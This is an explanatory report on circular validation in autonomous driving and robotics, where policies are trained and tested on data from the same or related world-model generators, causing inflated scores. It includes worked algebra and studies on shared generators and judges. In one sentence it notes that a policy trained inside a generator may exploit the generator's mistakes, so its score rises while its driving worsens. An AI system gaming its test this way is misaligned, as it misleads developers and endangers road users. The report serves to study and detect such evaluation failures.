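# Circular validation: testing autonomous systems on data from the generator that trained them

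## How one generator comes to supply both training and test data

Engineers train the software that runs self-driving cars and robot arms on examples. Most of these used to be recordings, such as camera footage from test drives or logs of a person guiding the arm through a task. Developers now make some of them with a generator, a learned model that produces images, video, other sensor data or whole scenes, and they also use generators to test the trained software. Sometimes the training and test data come from the same generator, or from two generators descended from the same parent model, a practice called circular validation. The same errors can then appear in both sets of data, in which case the test does not reveal them and the score is too high.

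### Policies, world models and two ways of testing

A perception model finds things in sensor data. Given a camera frame, it might output boxes around vehicles, the position of the lane lines, and the state of a traffic light. A policy turns sensor input into actions, which for a car usually means a short planned path. Some companies pass the perception model's output to a separate planner, while an end-to-end policy maps pixels to a path in one network.

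A world model is a generator that predicts what the sensors would show next, given the actions the vehicle or robot takes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, use the term more widely, for any learned or partly learned model that predicts how the parts of an environment that matter for a task will change. The driving simulators at issue here work at the level of sensors. Write $o_t$ for the camera images at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The model learns the distribution

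$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for its trained weights. A recorded drive supplies the right answers, since the next frame is already there. To simulate, a program draws a frame from this distribution, shows it to the policy, takes the policy's action, draws the next frame, and goes on.

In an open-loop test, the policy is given a recording, and the tester compares the path it plans with the one the human driver took. The policy's choices don't change the next frame, so a small steering error that would put a real car over the lane line after five seconds can't build up. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. A recording alone can't support that, because no camera filmed the view from where the car would have been had it swerved. Artists can build the street by hand, as they did for the simulator CARLA, software can reconstruct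 a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from a new position, or a world model can generate the view. A closed-loop test also needs a judge, which is the model, rule or person that decides whether the run succeeded.

### Why developers generate their tests

Serious accidents are too rare on real roads to supply much training or test data. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, estimates that human driving leads to about one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles and about one death per 100 million. A truck covers at most about 100,000 miles a year, so 1,000 trucks would need a year to cover the distance that contains, on average, one death. If deaths occur at random, that fleet would still have a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of encountering none, and a single death would provide almost no evidence about how the next software version will perform. Waabi argues that staging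 such accidents is unethical and often impossible.

Test tracks solve only part of this problem. Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* lists several difficulties. People have to coordinate the other vehicles by hand, so no two runs are quite the same, which makes it hard to compare software releases. Tracks also have only a few props, all of them real objects, which limits how dangerous a scenario can be. Robotics has a similar problem. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how trials use up hardware time, because after each one somebody must reset the objects and recover from anything that went wrong.

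A generator can produce a wrong-way driver on demand and reproduce the same one a month later, which makes it equally useful for testing and training. A policy that has never encountered a wrong-way driver needs examples of one as much as its testers do, and a company that has paid for a model that can generate them has little incentive to build a second, unrelated model for testing. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, lists development, training and evaluation together as requiring realistic simulation. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has separate headings for data engines, policy training and policy evaluation, though one model may serve all three purposes.

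### One dataset through the pipeline

NVIDIA has published an unusually full account of such a pipeline. Cosmos is its family of general video generators, and OmniDreams is a driving world model that NVIDIA made by further training a Cosmos model on driving footage. AlpaSim is the open-source simulator that runs the test and passes data between the parts, and Alpamayo is the policy that drives the car. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data move. Following one slice, meaning one defined subset of conditions, through the pipeline helps show what can go wrong. The slice used here is wheelchair users crossing the road at dusk.

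The process starts with real driving logs. NVIDIA's come from 15 countries and include about 16,600 hours of general driving, plus a more closely annotated set of 4,944 hours in 1.14 million clips. Software did much of the annotating: a detector drew boxes around road users, and a vision-language model wrote the captions. A filter then removed clips with unreliable sensor data or high uncertainty in the automatic labels. This filtering is sensible, but it is also the first step that may remove wheelchair users, because a low figure in bad light tends to produce uncertain labels.

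Next the engineers used a search tool called SIL-Wheel to find clips of conditions that ordinary driving under-represents, such as construction zones and vulnerable road users, and gave those clips extra weight in the generator's training. They used the same tool to sort 5,000 held-out clips into slices for evaluation. The only road users on the published list of categories are cyclists, pedestrians, motorcycles and strollers, so wheelchairs are missing. If the tool misses a condition, the engineers neither give it extra weight in training nor report a score for it in evaluation.

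The trained generator makes video from a first image, a text prompt for weather and light, and a schematic map with boxes for the road users. An engineer can change the prompt to turn noon into dusk, or add a box to put a person in the road. NVIDIA also trained a variant with some of the boxes randomly missing, so that an unusual object inserted into the first image, such as a stray animal, moves plausibly without a box to guide it. If the training data contained too few wheelchairs, a wheelchair in the video might move at the pace of a walking adult, and stop and turn like one.

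In the full cycle, the policy then trains on these scenes. Basant and colleagues describe NVIDIA's OmniDreams as "a data engine for balanced training and evaluation sets", but they report no policy trained on its output. They cite an earlier, related system, Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, whose developers found that synthetic footage from Cosmos improved both perception models and policies.

In the test that was carried out, Alpamayo 1.5 drove through generated scenes for 20 seconds at a time and replanned its path every 533 milliseconds, while AlpaSim counted collisions and departures from the road. A team unhappy with the count would generate more scenes of the kind that caused trouble, train the next version on them, and test it on another generated batch. If the generator's wheelchairs moved like pedestrians, the new version would learn to predict that motion, and its prediction would be correct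 every time in the new batch.

### What the developers document

Most published accounts describe platforms that can be used for both training and testing. Fewer report that a particular policy was both trained and tested on the same platform.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, comes closest to describing the whole cycle. It describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic (policy, test world and judge) that all derive from one Foundation Model. The Driver learns by trial and error in the Simulator, from rewards and penalties. When the Critic flags poor behaviour on a real driverless trip, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the improved Driver in the Simulator, and has the Critic verify the fix. Waymo therefore trains and tests the Driver in the same Simulator, and judges it with a Critic derived from the same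 Foundation Model.

Waymo also uses real-world checks. A separate onboard layer verifies each planned path, a safety review precedes any release, and developers continue to receive failures from the fleet, which had driven well over 100 million driverless miles at the time. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replicate that experience. It does not state whether the scenes used to test a fix come from a different source than those used to train it. The post therefore shows that training and test data have a common source, but not whether errors get through unnoticed.

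Two months later Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data and is built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. It creates the realistic environments in Waymo's simulation. Engineers can use text prompts to add a tornado or an elephant, change the road layout, or send a recorded drive down a route the car never took. The company presents this as both preparation for the Driver and a "more rigorous safety benchmark". Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported explicitly that the model is used for training. Waymo's announcement does not compare generated results with real ones.

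World Labs describes using one engine both to train and to test robot policies, and checking the results on physical robots. The engine rebuilds a physical task, such as packing a box with two arms, as a simulation and then varies the objects, clutter, physics and camera position. The company reports that policies trained entirely in simulation then worked on physical robots. It also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the real machine and where they would fail. Trials on physical robots are a more useful check than any measure of how good the video looks, because the generator does not produce their results.

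At NVIDIA, Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a newer world model, *BirdDreams*, from an OmniDreams checkpoint and trained it on about 670 hours from the same closely annotated logs. It is for testing in dangerous situations, where it matters that other cars react. When OmniDreams replays recorded traffic, the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the policy does. They evaluated BirdDreams with video metrics and a viewer study, in which 25 participants preferred its traffic in 57% of 375 comparisons and that of an OmniDreams baseline in 24%. They report no road tests. A developer who trained on footage from one model and tested in the other would nominally be using two generators, but both have the same parent and were trained on much of the same footage.

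Basant and colleagues also turned OmniDreams itself into a policy. They kept the video-predicting network, added a small component that outputs 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds, and tested the result against three camera configurations of Alpamayo 1.5. Some of these tests ran inside OmniDreams, where the policy and the test world shared an origin. The new policy had the fewest incidents of the four there, but it also came first in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, so the shared origin cannot fully explain its lead. However, NuRec is still a simulator, and the real-world evidence in this work consists of recordings and reconstructions, with no test drives.

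Researchers outside NVIDIA also use AlpaSim as a benchmark. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that its small policy, with 68 million parameters, outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 there. It also notes that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's weights but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. Nobody outside the company can therefore check what those data have in common with a given test.

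Wayve mostly describes its GAIA generators as tools for testing, though its chief scientist, Jamie Shotton, told the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that GAIA-2 would create "more challenging test and training environments". James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that Wayve designed GAIA-2's successor to speed up the evaluation and validation of its driving AI. According to the GAIA-2 report, that generator can take the internal representations of a proprietary driving model as input. This might let errors pass between the driving model and the generated test environment even if the model never trains on a generated frame. It is unknown whether this happens, and the public accounts do not show any Wayve driving model that was both trained and tested on GAIA video.

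### What makes a validation circular

Circular validation is testing a system on data that share errors with its training data because both sets have a common source. The training generator and the test generator are the models that produced each set. They may be the same model, related models or unrelated models, and even unrelated models may have learned from the same logs or automatic labels. A shared blind spot is a real-world condition that both sets omit or misrepresent. The wheelchairs at dusk would be one, whether the filter removed them or the generator made them move incorrectly. Perception models face the same risk in open-loop tests when generated images are used for both training and testing.

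The definition of circular validation requires both a common source and a common error. A generator that renders rain correctly can supply rain for both training and testing without harm. A company's use of one platform for both is a reason to look for shared errors, but does not by itself prove that there are any. The key measure is inflation, the amount by which a system's score on generated data (its generated-test score) exceeds its score on real data (its real-test score). Inflation is negative when the real-test score is higher.

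Circular validation differs from overfitting to a test set, which happens when a team checks version after version against the same thousand scenes and keeps whichever does best, until the choice reflects the quirks of those scenes. Fresh scenes expose overfitting, but they do not expose circular validation if they come from the same generator. Ten thousand new dusk crossings, each from a new random seed, will all contain wheelchairs that move like pedestrians. Basant and colleagues took the usual precaution of excluding from the test every scene on which their OmniDreams-derived policy had trained. This protects against memorised scenes but does not catch an error that the generator puts into all scenes.

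Circular validation is distinct from the gap between simulation and reality, which includes every way a simulator differs from the world and can lower a policy's score. For example, a policy trained only on real footage may brake unnecessarily when it encounters the odd textures of generated video. Its score on the generated test then falls below its score on the real one, and the developer notices the problem and investigates. If the policy has instead trained on video with the same odd textures, it doesn't brake for them and its score is higher, even though the simulator is no more realistic and the car may drive no better on an actual street. Circularity depends on both the policy and the test, so the same generated test can be circular for one policy and informative about another that learned from independent recordings.

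## How a shared generator distorts the measured score

A shared generator can inflate the measured score by producing a condition too often or too rarely, or by depicting it wrongly. A little algebra separates the two effects, which is useful because a tester can correct wrong proportions with traffic statistics but needs real examples of the condition to correct a wrong depiction.

### The error, slice by slice

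Divide the cases a system may encounter into slices that don't overlap and that together cover everything. For slice $k$, write $p_k$ for its share of real cases and $g_k$ for its share of the generated test. Write $r_k$ for the system's error rate on real cases in that slice and $s_k$ for its error rate on generated ones. The real error rate is then $R = \sum_k p_k r_k$, while the test measures $M = \sum_k g_k s_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k p_k s_k$ gives

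$$R - M = \sum_k (p_k - g_k)\,s_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k\,(r_k - s_k).$$

If the score is the percentage of cases the system gets right, $R - M$ is the inflation. The first sum is the part due to wrong proportions and the second is the part due to wrong depiction. The quantity added and subtracted, $\sum_k p_k s_k$, is the result a tester gets by reweighting, which means keeping the generated result for each slice but combining the slices in their real proportions. Reweighting therefore removes the first sum and leaves the second.

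The formula holds for any generated test, circular or not, but circularity affects the error rates. A detector trained on a generator's wheelchairs gets better at finding wheelchairs from that generator, so $s_k$ falls. If the generated wheelchairs don't look like real ones, $r_k$ may stay the same or even rise.

How finely the tester slices the data determines how much of the error counts as wrong depiction. Suppose real wheelchairs are half manual and half powered, but the generator produces nine manual ones for every powered one and draws both correctly. If all wheelchairs share a single slice, $r_k$ and $s_k$ differ and the depiction looks wrong. Only the proportions are wrong if each kind has its own slice, and the tester can fix those.

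### A worked example

Suppose a pedestrian detector is trained and tested on images from the same generator, and wheelchair users at dusk are hard to detect. In this hypothetical example, the detector misses 60% of them on real streets but only 5% in generated images, because the generator gives all its wheelchairs much the same outline and the detector has learned it.

| | Share of real pedestrians | Share of generated pedestrians | Missed in reality | Missed in generated images |
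|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard type | 2% | 0.1% | 60% | 5% |
| All others | 98% | 99.9% | 1% | 1% |

The two miss rates are

$$R = 0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 2.18\%,$$
$$M = 0.001 \times 0.05 + 0.999 \times 0.01 = 1.00\%.$$

The detector misses 2.18% of pedestrians, more than twice the 1.00% measured in the test. Of the 1.18-point difference, the generator's wrong proportion of wheelchair users accounts for $0.019 \times 0.05 - 0.019 \times 0.01$, or 0.08 points, and its wrong depiction of them accounts for $0.02 \times 0.55$, or 1.10 points. If a team learns the true share of wheelchair users and reweights its results, its estimate will rise only from 1.00% to 1.08%, about half the true rate.

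The proportions also matter. If the team fixed only the depiction, the measured rate would rise only to 1.06%, because the test would still contain so few wheelchair users. Fixing both would raise it to 2.18%. Most of the gap comes from the two faults together, and the formula counts that joint effect as depiction. An equally valid version, $\sum_k (p_k - g_k) r_k + \sum_k g_k (r_k - s_k)$, attributes 1.12 of the 1.18 points to proportions. The first version is more useful in practice because it follows the order in which a team can work. Counting wheelchair users in traffic is much easier than collecting enough labelled images of them to measure $r_k$.

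Using more generated images doesn't correct the error. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94% to 1.07% with 100,000 generated pedestrians, and from 0.98% to 1.02% with a million. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it narrows around the wrong value. About 155 randomly chosen real pedestrians would give an estimate with a typical error no larger than that from an unlimited number of generated ones.

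The list of failures is misleading too. Among 100,000 real pedestrians, the hard type causes 1,200 of the detector's 2,180 misses. Among 100,000 generated pedestrians, only about 100 are of the hard type, and they account for five of roughly 1,000 misses. An engineer using the generated results to decide what to fix next would reasonably ignore the hard type.

Suppose a second detector is trained on independent recordings. It misses 20% of the hard type on real streets and 30% in the test, because the generated wheelchairs differ from those in its training recordings. It matches the first detector on all other pedestrians. Its overall miss rate is 1.03% in the test and 1.38% on real streets. It ranks second in the test, although the first detector misses 58% more pedestrians on real streets.

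### Wrong proportions in driving world models

In a closed-loop test, the relevant shares include those of future events, such as how often the car ahead brakes after a given stretch of driving. A tester can't simply compare frequencies, because a recording shows only one of the possible continuations. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a method from weather forecasting instead. They had each world model continue the same two-second clip 16 times, then measured a quantity in every continuation, such as the gap to the car ahead four seconds later. If the model's probabilities are correct, the real gap is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the generated gaps, so it should lie outside their range in 2 cases out of 17, or 11.8%.

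Liu and colleagues tested eleven models on 200 clips from the driving dataset Argoverse 2, and the figure ranged from 28% to 61%. The driving model Orbis 2 did best. The figure was 29.5% for Cosmos3-Nano, which comes from the NVIDIA family that also produced the parent of OmniDreams. In one clip, which Liu and colleagues picked to illustrate the failure, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 continuations.

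Faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the result. Liu and colleagues used the same tracking software on the real and generated video, and first put the real video through each model's own image compression so that both had the same artefacts. They also fixed their main hypotheses and analysis before measuring any test clip. But no policy drove in these videos, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a shared generator inflates the score. Tests are too easy if a model leaves out hard braking, and too hard if it leaves out the cases where traffic clears. A failure rate measured in a world model predicts the real rate only if the model generates each future as often as it occurs on the road, and none of the eleven models met that condition.

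### Conditions the generator leaves out

Reweighting needs at least a few generated examples of each slice. When $g_k = 0$, there is no $s_k$ to weight, and the test contains no information about that slice.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a theorem about this for two-class classifiers. They assume that the correct label for an image is the same whether the image is real or generated. If the generator covers everything that occurs in reality, and produces no real condition too rarely, a classifier that learns from enough generated data will also do well on real data. If the generator misses part of reality, the guarantee fails, because a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers then contains one that is almost perfect on generated data and almost as bad as possible on the missing part. No amount of generated data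 can distinguish it from a good classifier, since the two disagree only where the generator produces nothing.

Making the generated images very close to the real ones doesn't solve the problem. The proof holds however small the Wasserstein distance between them, which is roughly how far the generated images would have to shift to become the real ones. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how abruptly both the classifier's output and the true label probabilities may change between similar images. The bound then depends on how often a real image is too far from the generated ones, which is hard to check without real images.

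They also built such a classifier. They took 10,400 real photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a vision-language model caption them, and gave the captions to four current image generators. Then they trained a network on the generated images with correct labels and the real ones with wrong labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of generated images and up to 99.25% of real ones. Nobody would train a network this way by accident, so the experiment shows that the worst case is possible, but not that it is common.

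Their results for ordinary training are more encouraging. They trained 90 network architectures from 14 families on generated images alone and compared each network's error on generated and real test images. For each generator the two errors were correlated, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92, so a network that did better on generated images usually did better on real ones. Such a test can help in choosing an architecture, but it doesn't establish how large the error on real images will be, because two errors can correlate perfectly while one is ten times the other. The average error over all images is also a poor guide to the error on a slice that makes up 2% of them.

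Developers generate data mostly for conditions they have few recordings of. To find out whether the added data helped, they need a real test set that represents the condition and is large enough to give a reliable estimate, but if they had those recordings, they might not have needed the generator. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) calls this a circular dependency.

### The first controlled experiment

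Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured inflation directly on tabular data rather than images. They split each real dataset in two and trained a CTGAN generator on 5,000 records from one part, then used it to produce 5,000 artificial records. They trained a small neural network on 80% of the artificial records and tested it on both the remaining 20% and real records that neither the network nor the generator had seen. They did this with 20 generators per dataset that differed only in their random seeds.

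The score was AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Moons and Circles are artificial point patterns that stand in for real data here. SEER contains records of prostate cancer patients, Adult Income is census data, and the Covid-19 records come from Mexico.

| Dataset | Real-test AUC | Same-generator AUC | Inflation |
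|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.775 | 0.892 | +0.117 |
| Circles | 0.508 | 0.819 | +0.311 |
| SEER | 0.711 | 0.877 | +0.166 |
| Adult Income | 0.785 | 0.784 | −0.001 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | −0.080 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | +0.103 |

On Circles, the network did no better than guessing on real data, yet its score on generated data would have looked respectable. Circles accounts for about 60% of the total inflation, and without it the mean inflation falls to 0.05. The Adult Income score wasn't inflated, and the generated test's score for Covid-19 was too low. Sharing a generator therefore doesn't inflate every score, and the average inflation of 0.103 doesn't justify a standard correction.

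Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the inflation to generators that overfit, reproducing accidental patterns in the 5,000 records they were trained on. The network learns those patterns from the generated training data and scores higher because the generated test data contain them too. To test this explanation, they varied the number of layers in the generator for SEER. The same-generator score rose as the generator got deeper, while the real-test score hardly changed. When the generator was too simple, the same-generator score was slightly too low. Testing on records from the other 19 generators removed the upward bias and left a slight downward one.

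The same mechanism can change which model a team would choose. In a comparison of seven types of model on SEER, logistic regression, the simplest, came first on real records with an AUC of 0.869, and a deep neural network came last with 0.767. On records from the generator that produced the training data, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, rose from fourth place to first, and logistic regression fell to fourth. The deep network's AUC was 0.082 higher on the generated records than on the real ones, while logistic regression's was 0.003 lower. Flexible models can copy more of a generator's accidental patterns, so testing on its data raises their scores more.

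The AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.19 between runs, often more than the difference between neighbouring models, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the overall pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues found further support for the pattern when they varied the size of the generated dataset from 500 to 20,000 records. The same-generator test overrated the complex models more when the dataset was larger, because the models had more material from which to learn the generator's mistakes.

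### Replications with images

The closest replication with images is by Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They mainly studied whether newer text-to-image models make better training data, but they also tested classifiers on images from the same generator that made the training images. They had each of 13 generators make 500 images for each of 200 categories from the photograph collection ImageNet, with little more than the category's name as the prompt. They then trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on each generator's images alone.

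Every classifier trained on generated images scored higher on images from the same generator than on real photographs. The gap between the two scores ranged from 21 to 89 percentage points. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, accuracy was 79.6% on generated images and 45.5% on real ones. With Qwen-Image, from 2025, it was 97.9% on generated images and 9.9% on real ones. A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0% on the real test.

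Anyone who used the same-generator score to pick a source of training data would have chosen SDXL Turbo, at 99.2%. The classifier trained on its images got 10.3% of real photographs right, the second-worst result of the 13. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had the best result on real photographs, came eleventh on the same-generator test.

Object detection showed the same gap. A detector trained on Qwen-Image pictures had an average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, of 69.5 on generated images and 3.1 on real ones. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 25.5 and 11.9. An automatic labelling model, SAM3, supplied the boxes for both real and generated images, so its errors affect both sets of scores.

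Not all of this inflation comes from shared training. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs also did fairly well on generated images. The newer generators tend to put one clear object in the middle of a plain or blurred background, which makes their images easy to classify regardless of a classifier's training data. The images also cover only a narrow part of the variety in real photographs and render fine texture badly, so classifiers trained on them do poorly on real photographs. Prompting with detailed captions written from real photographs improved accuracy on the real test. Developers who make driving video from maps and first frames give the generator far more guidance than a category name does, so the 88-point inflation doesn't predict how much driving scores would be inflated.

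*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tests whether synthetic drone-view images lead to the same choice of detector as real ones. In one of its two cases, which uses object classes from the drone dataset VisDrone, all four detectors had higher average precision on synthetic images than on real ones, and the top detector differed between the two. In the other case, debris on roads, the same detector came first on both. The change of winner is based on point estimates, so it could reflect a small chance difference. The experiment varies the test images but does not examine the source of the training images, so it addresses only the test side of circular validation.

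No one appears to have published the full experiment for driving, which would train one perception model or policy on a generator's video and another on independent data, then test both on more video from that generator and on real roads or recordings. NVIDIA's comparison of its OmniDreams-derived policy in OmniDreams and NuRec covers part of this, but both are simulators. The size of the inflation in driving is therefore unknown. The reasons to expect some are the algebra, the tabular and image experiments, and the evidence that driving world models get proportions wrong.

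### Fail2Drive

Researchers usually train and test driving models in CARLA, a hand-built simulator, on the same kinds of scenario with the same stock of objects. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured what happens when the test contains something new. They made 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same location and traffic goals but one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a car parked at an odd angle. According to KE:SAI's *Talks*, which summarises a lecture by Geiger, the pairs include 30 unseen objects and 70 new scenarios.

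Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven models that learned to drive from data. On average, the models successfully completed 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the changed ones. The average drop was 22.8% relative to each model's original success rate. They also tested a rule-based driver that reads the true positions of objects from the simulator, which they had extended to handle the new scenarios. Its success rate went from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the new routes were solvable.

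The ranking changed as well. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also receives the true positions of objects, ranked first on familiar routes with 85.0% but dropped to 58.0% on unfamiliar ones. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, dropped less, from 78.5% to 61.1%, and took first place.

The individual failures resemble those of the wheelchair detector. PlanT 2.0 always drove around roadworks that blocked its lane, but when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to steer around cones, which in ordinary CARLA tests looks the same as steering around obstacles. In another scenario, a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models, including TransFuser++, scored close to 100 on the matching familiar routes and 0 here,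 even though TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures distance and isn't affected by a picture.

The combined score of the four strongest models fell by an average of only 7.2% when the changed object still called for slowing down or stopping, as with a stop sign partly covered by snow. It fell by 53.6% in scenarios that called for new behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

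Fail2Drive is a related case, but it is not an instance of circular validation by a learned generator. CARLA's gaps are easy to list because they come from the limited number of objects and scenarios its builders made, whereas a learned generator's gaps come from its training data and are much harder to find. Fail2Drive also has no real-test score. Both routes in a pair run in CARLA, so any error in its lighting or physics affects both and cancels out in the comparison. The loss on a real road could be larger. The 100 pairs also don't represent real traffic, since Gerstenecker and colleagues chose the changes for being unusual. The benchmark therefore estimates something like $r_k - s_k$ for selected slices, with no $p_k$ to turn the differences into an overall error. It does show that a driving model can do well on a test that shares its training scenarios without having learned what the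 test was supposed to measure.

### When the score is too low

Inflation is negative when the generated test is harder than reality. As with the unnecessary braking described earlier, the most common reason is that generated video is unfamiliar to a system trained only on real footage, so $s_k$ is larger than $r_k$. Researchers use this effect to grade generators. *WorldLens* (2025) takes perception models trained on real footage, runs them on generated driving video, and uses the drop in performance to measure how far the video is from reality. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), a detector trained on real footage reached 82% of its normal performance on a generated copy of the validation set from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

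Training on generated video can close this gap without making the car any safer, and a team that saw only the generated test would find it hard to distinguish the change from real progress. If the policy learns by trial and error inside the generator, it may even learn to exploit the generator's mistakes, so its score can rise while its driving gets worse.

Proportions can also lower the score, since engineers often deliberately include more hard cases in a test than occur in reality. If the hard type from the worked example made up 20% of the test, and the generator drew it accurately enough that the detector missed 60% of cases in both the test and the real world, the measured miss rate would be 12.8% against a real 2.18%. Reweighting the results to match real proportions fully corrects this error, because only the proportions are wrong.

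A generator may tend to produce difficult situations even if nobody asked for them. Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, Vista, VaViM and Wan2.1-VACE tended to put the car ahead too close, while Epona and DrivingWorld put it too far away. A policy would probably look more dangerous than it is in the first three and safer than it is in the other two.

Incorrect labels also distort the score. When an engineer asks for a pedestrian and the generator leaves it out, a detector that correctly reports an empty road is scored as having missed the pedestrian. Blurred or ambiguous figures have a similar effect, whatever data the system trained on.

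Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. The detector in the worked example has a real miss rate of 2.18%. If image artefacts made it miss 2.18% of ordinary pedestrians in the generated test instead of 1%, its measured miss rate would also be 2.18%. It would still miss 60% of wheelchair users at dusk on real streets, compared with 5% in the test. Agreement between overall scores is therefore weak evidence that a generated test is sound, and a tester has to compare real and generated results within each slice that matters.

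## Checking what the training and test data have in common

Comparing real and generated results within a slice requires real recordings of it, and these are scarce for the conditions developers most want to generate. Before anyone collects more, a tester can trace how the developer made the training and test data and list every source the two sets share. This audit narrows down which errors the sets could have in common, and therefore which slices most need real recordings, but it doesn't measure how much those errors inflate test scores.

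### Six links to trace

Training and test data can have a common source at six points. The table starts with the most direct link.

| Shared link | Record that reveals it | What to do if the supplier won't provide the record |
|---|---|---|
| Generator checkpoint | Hash of the weights file, stored with every generated clip | Assume one checkpoint and take test data from another source |
| Model family | Training configuration that names the starting weights and any reused components | Assume kinship and compare the two generators' errors |
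| Pretraining data | List of datasets with sources, dates and hours | Assume overlap and add real recordings from after the generator's release |
| Real logs | Drive identifiers for every prompt frame, map and fine-tuning clip | Record new drives on new routes |
| Labelling model | Name and version of each labeller, and the share of labels that people corrected | Have people label a random sample from scratch |
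| Judge or quality filter | Judge's version and instructions, filter's thresholds, and the rejected clips | Have people review random passes, failures and unfiltered clips |

If a supplier does not disclose part of how its data were produced, that part should be treated as shared between the training and test data. A supplier whose data are independent can usually prove it with little effort. Some extra testing is better than the risk of missing a dangerous failure because the data were wrongly assumed to be independent.

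A checkpoint is a saved set of trained weights. Two datasets from the same checkpoint can share every error the generator makes, including accidental ones that would disappear if its developer trained it again. New prompts and random seeds produce new scenes, but the datasets can still share these errors. Product names don't reliably show whether two datasets came from the same checkpoint, because a supplier can change the weights without changing the name. A hash, a short code computed from the weights file, is more reliable, and two companies can compare hashes without showing each other the weights.

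Related generators share whatever their later training didn't change. BirdDreams started from an OmniDreams checkpoint, which came from Cosmos. If Cosmos drew wheelchairs whose wheels slid instead of turning, and the driving footage contained few wheelchairs, both later models would probably draw them the same way. Two generators can also share a component, such as the network that compresses images, which limits the fine detail that either can render.

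Generators that share no weights may still have learned from the same public video. They would then tend to omit the same things and get the same proportions wrong. Van Breugel and colleagues advise publishers of generated data to state the class of model that made it and how much data that model was trained on, and to keep each generator's output separate. For driving data, an auditor also needs to know the places, dates and cameras. KE:SAI gives a partial example for its small policy, listing about 1,650 hours from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 hours from nuPlan, and 7 hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes.

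Real logs can enter a generator as fine-tuning data or as prompts. A clip that begins with a recorded frame keeps that recording's street, camera position and traffic. If training and test clips begin with frames from the same drive, the policy is tested on a street that was in its training data. The same drives may also appear in the real test set that a team believes is held out, so the audit should cover the real data too.

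A shared labelling model can corrupt the real-test score as well. Suppose an automatic detector misses wheelchair users at dusk. The training labels will omit them, and the policy may learn to ignore them. If the same detector labels the real test recordings, ignoring a wheelchair user counts as correct. The two scores can then agree while both are wrong. Checking only the boxes the detector drew won't reveal the people it missed, so people need to label some frames without seeing its output.

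The last thing the training and test data can share is the model that decides which clips to keep or which runs succeeded. A filter that rejects blurred or ambiguous clips can remove the same hard cases from both. If the judge and the policy derive from the same parent model, as Waymo's Critic and Driver do, the judge may rate the policy's bad manoeuvres as acceptable.

Research on search engines gives some idea of how much a shared judge can affect results. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's relevance ratings with those of human experts for 82 queries, 31 of them written by language models. They estimate that using GPT-4's ratings raised mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, by 0.069 in general and by a further 0.032 for systems built on GPT models. On a second measure, the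 general rise was 0.207, and the further rise for GPT-based systems was too small to distinguish from zero. The order of the systems changed less than their scores. These results come from one collection of queries, but they suggest that a shared judge may distort a claimed success rate more than a comparison between two policies.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared confident errors on science questions, but the evidence is weak because it used only 46 questions. Both studies used written multiple-choice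 questions. Judges of driving video may behave differently, but their agreement doesn't prove that a run succeeded.

### Looking for undisclosed kinship

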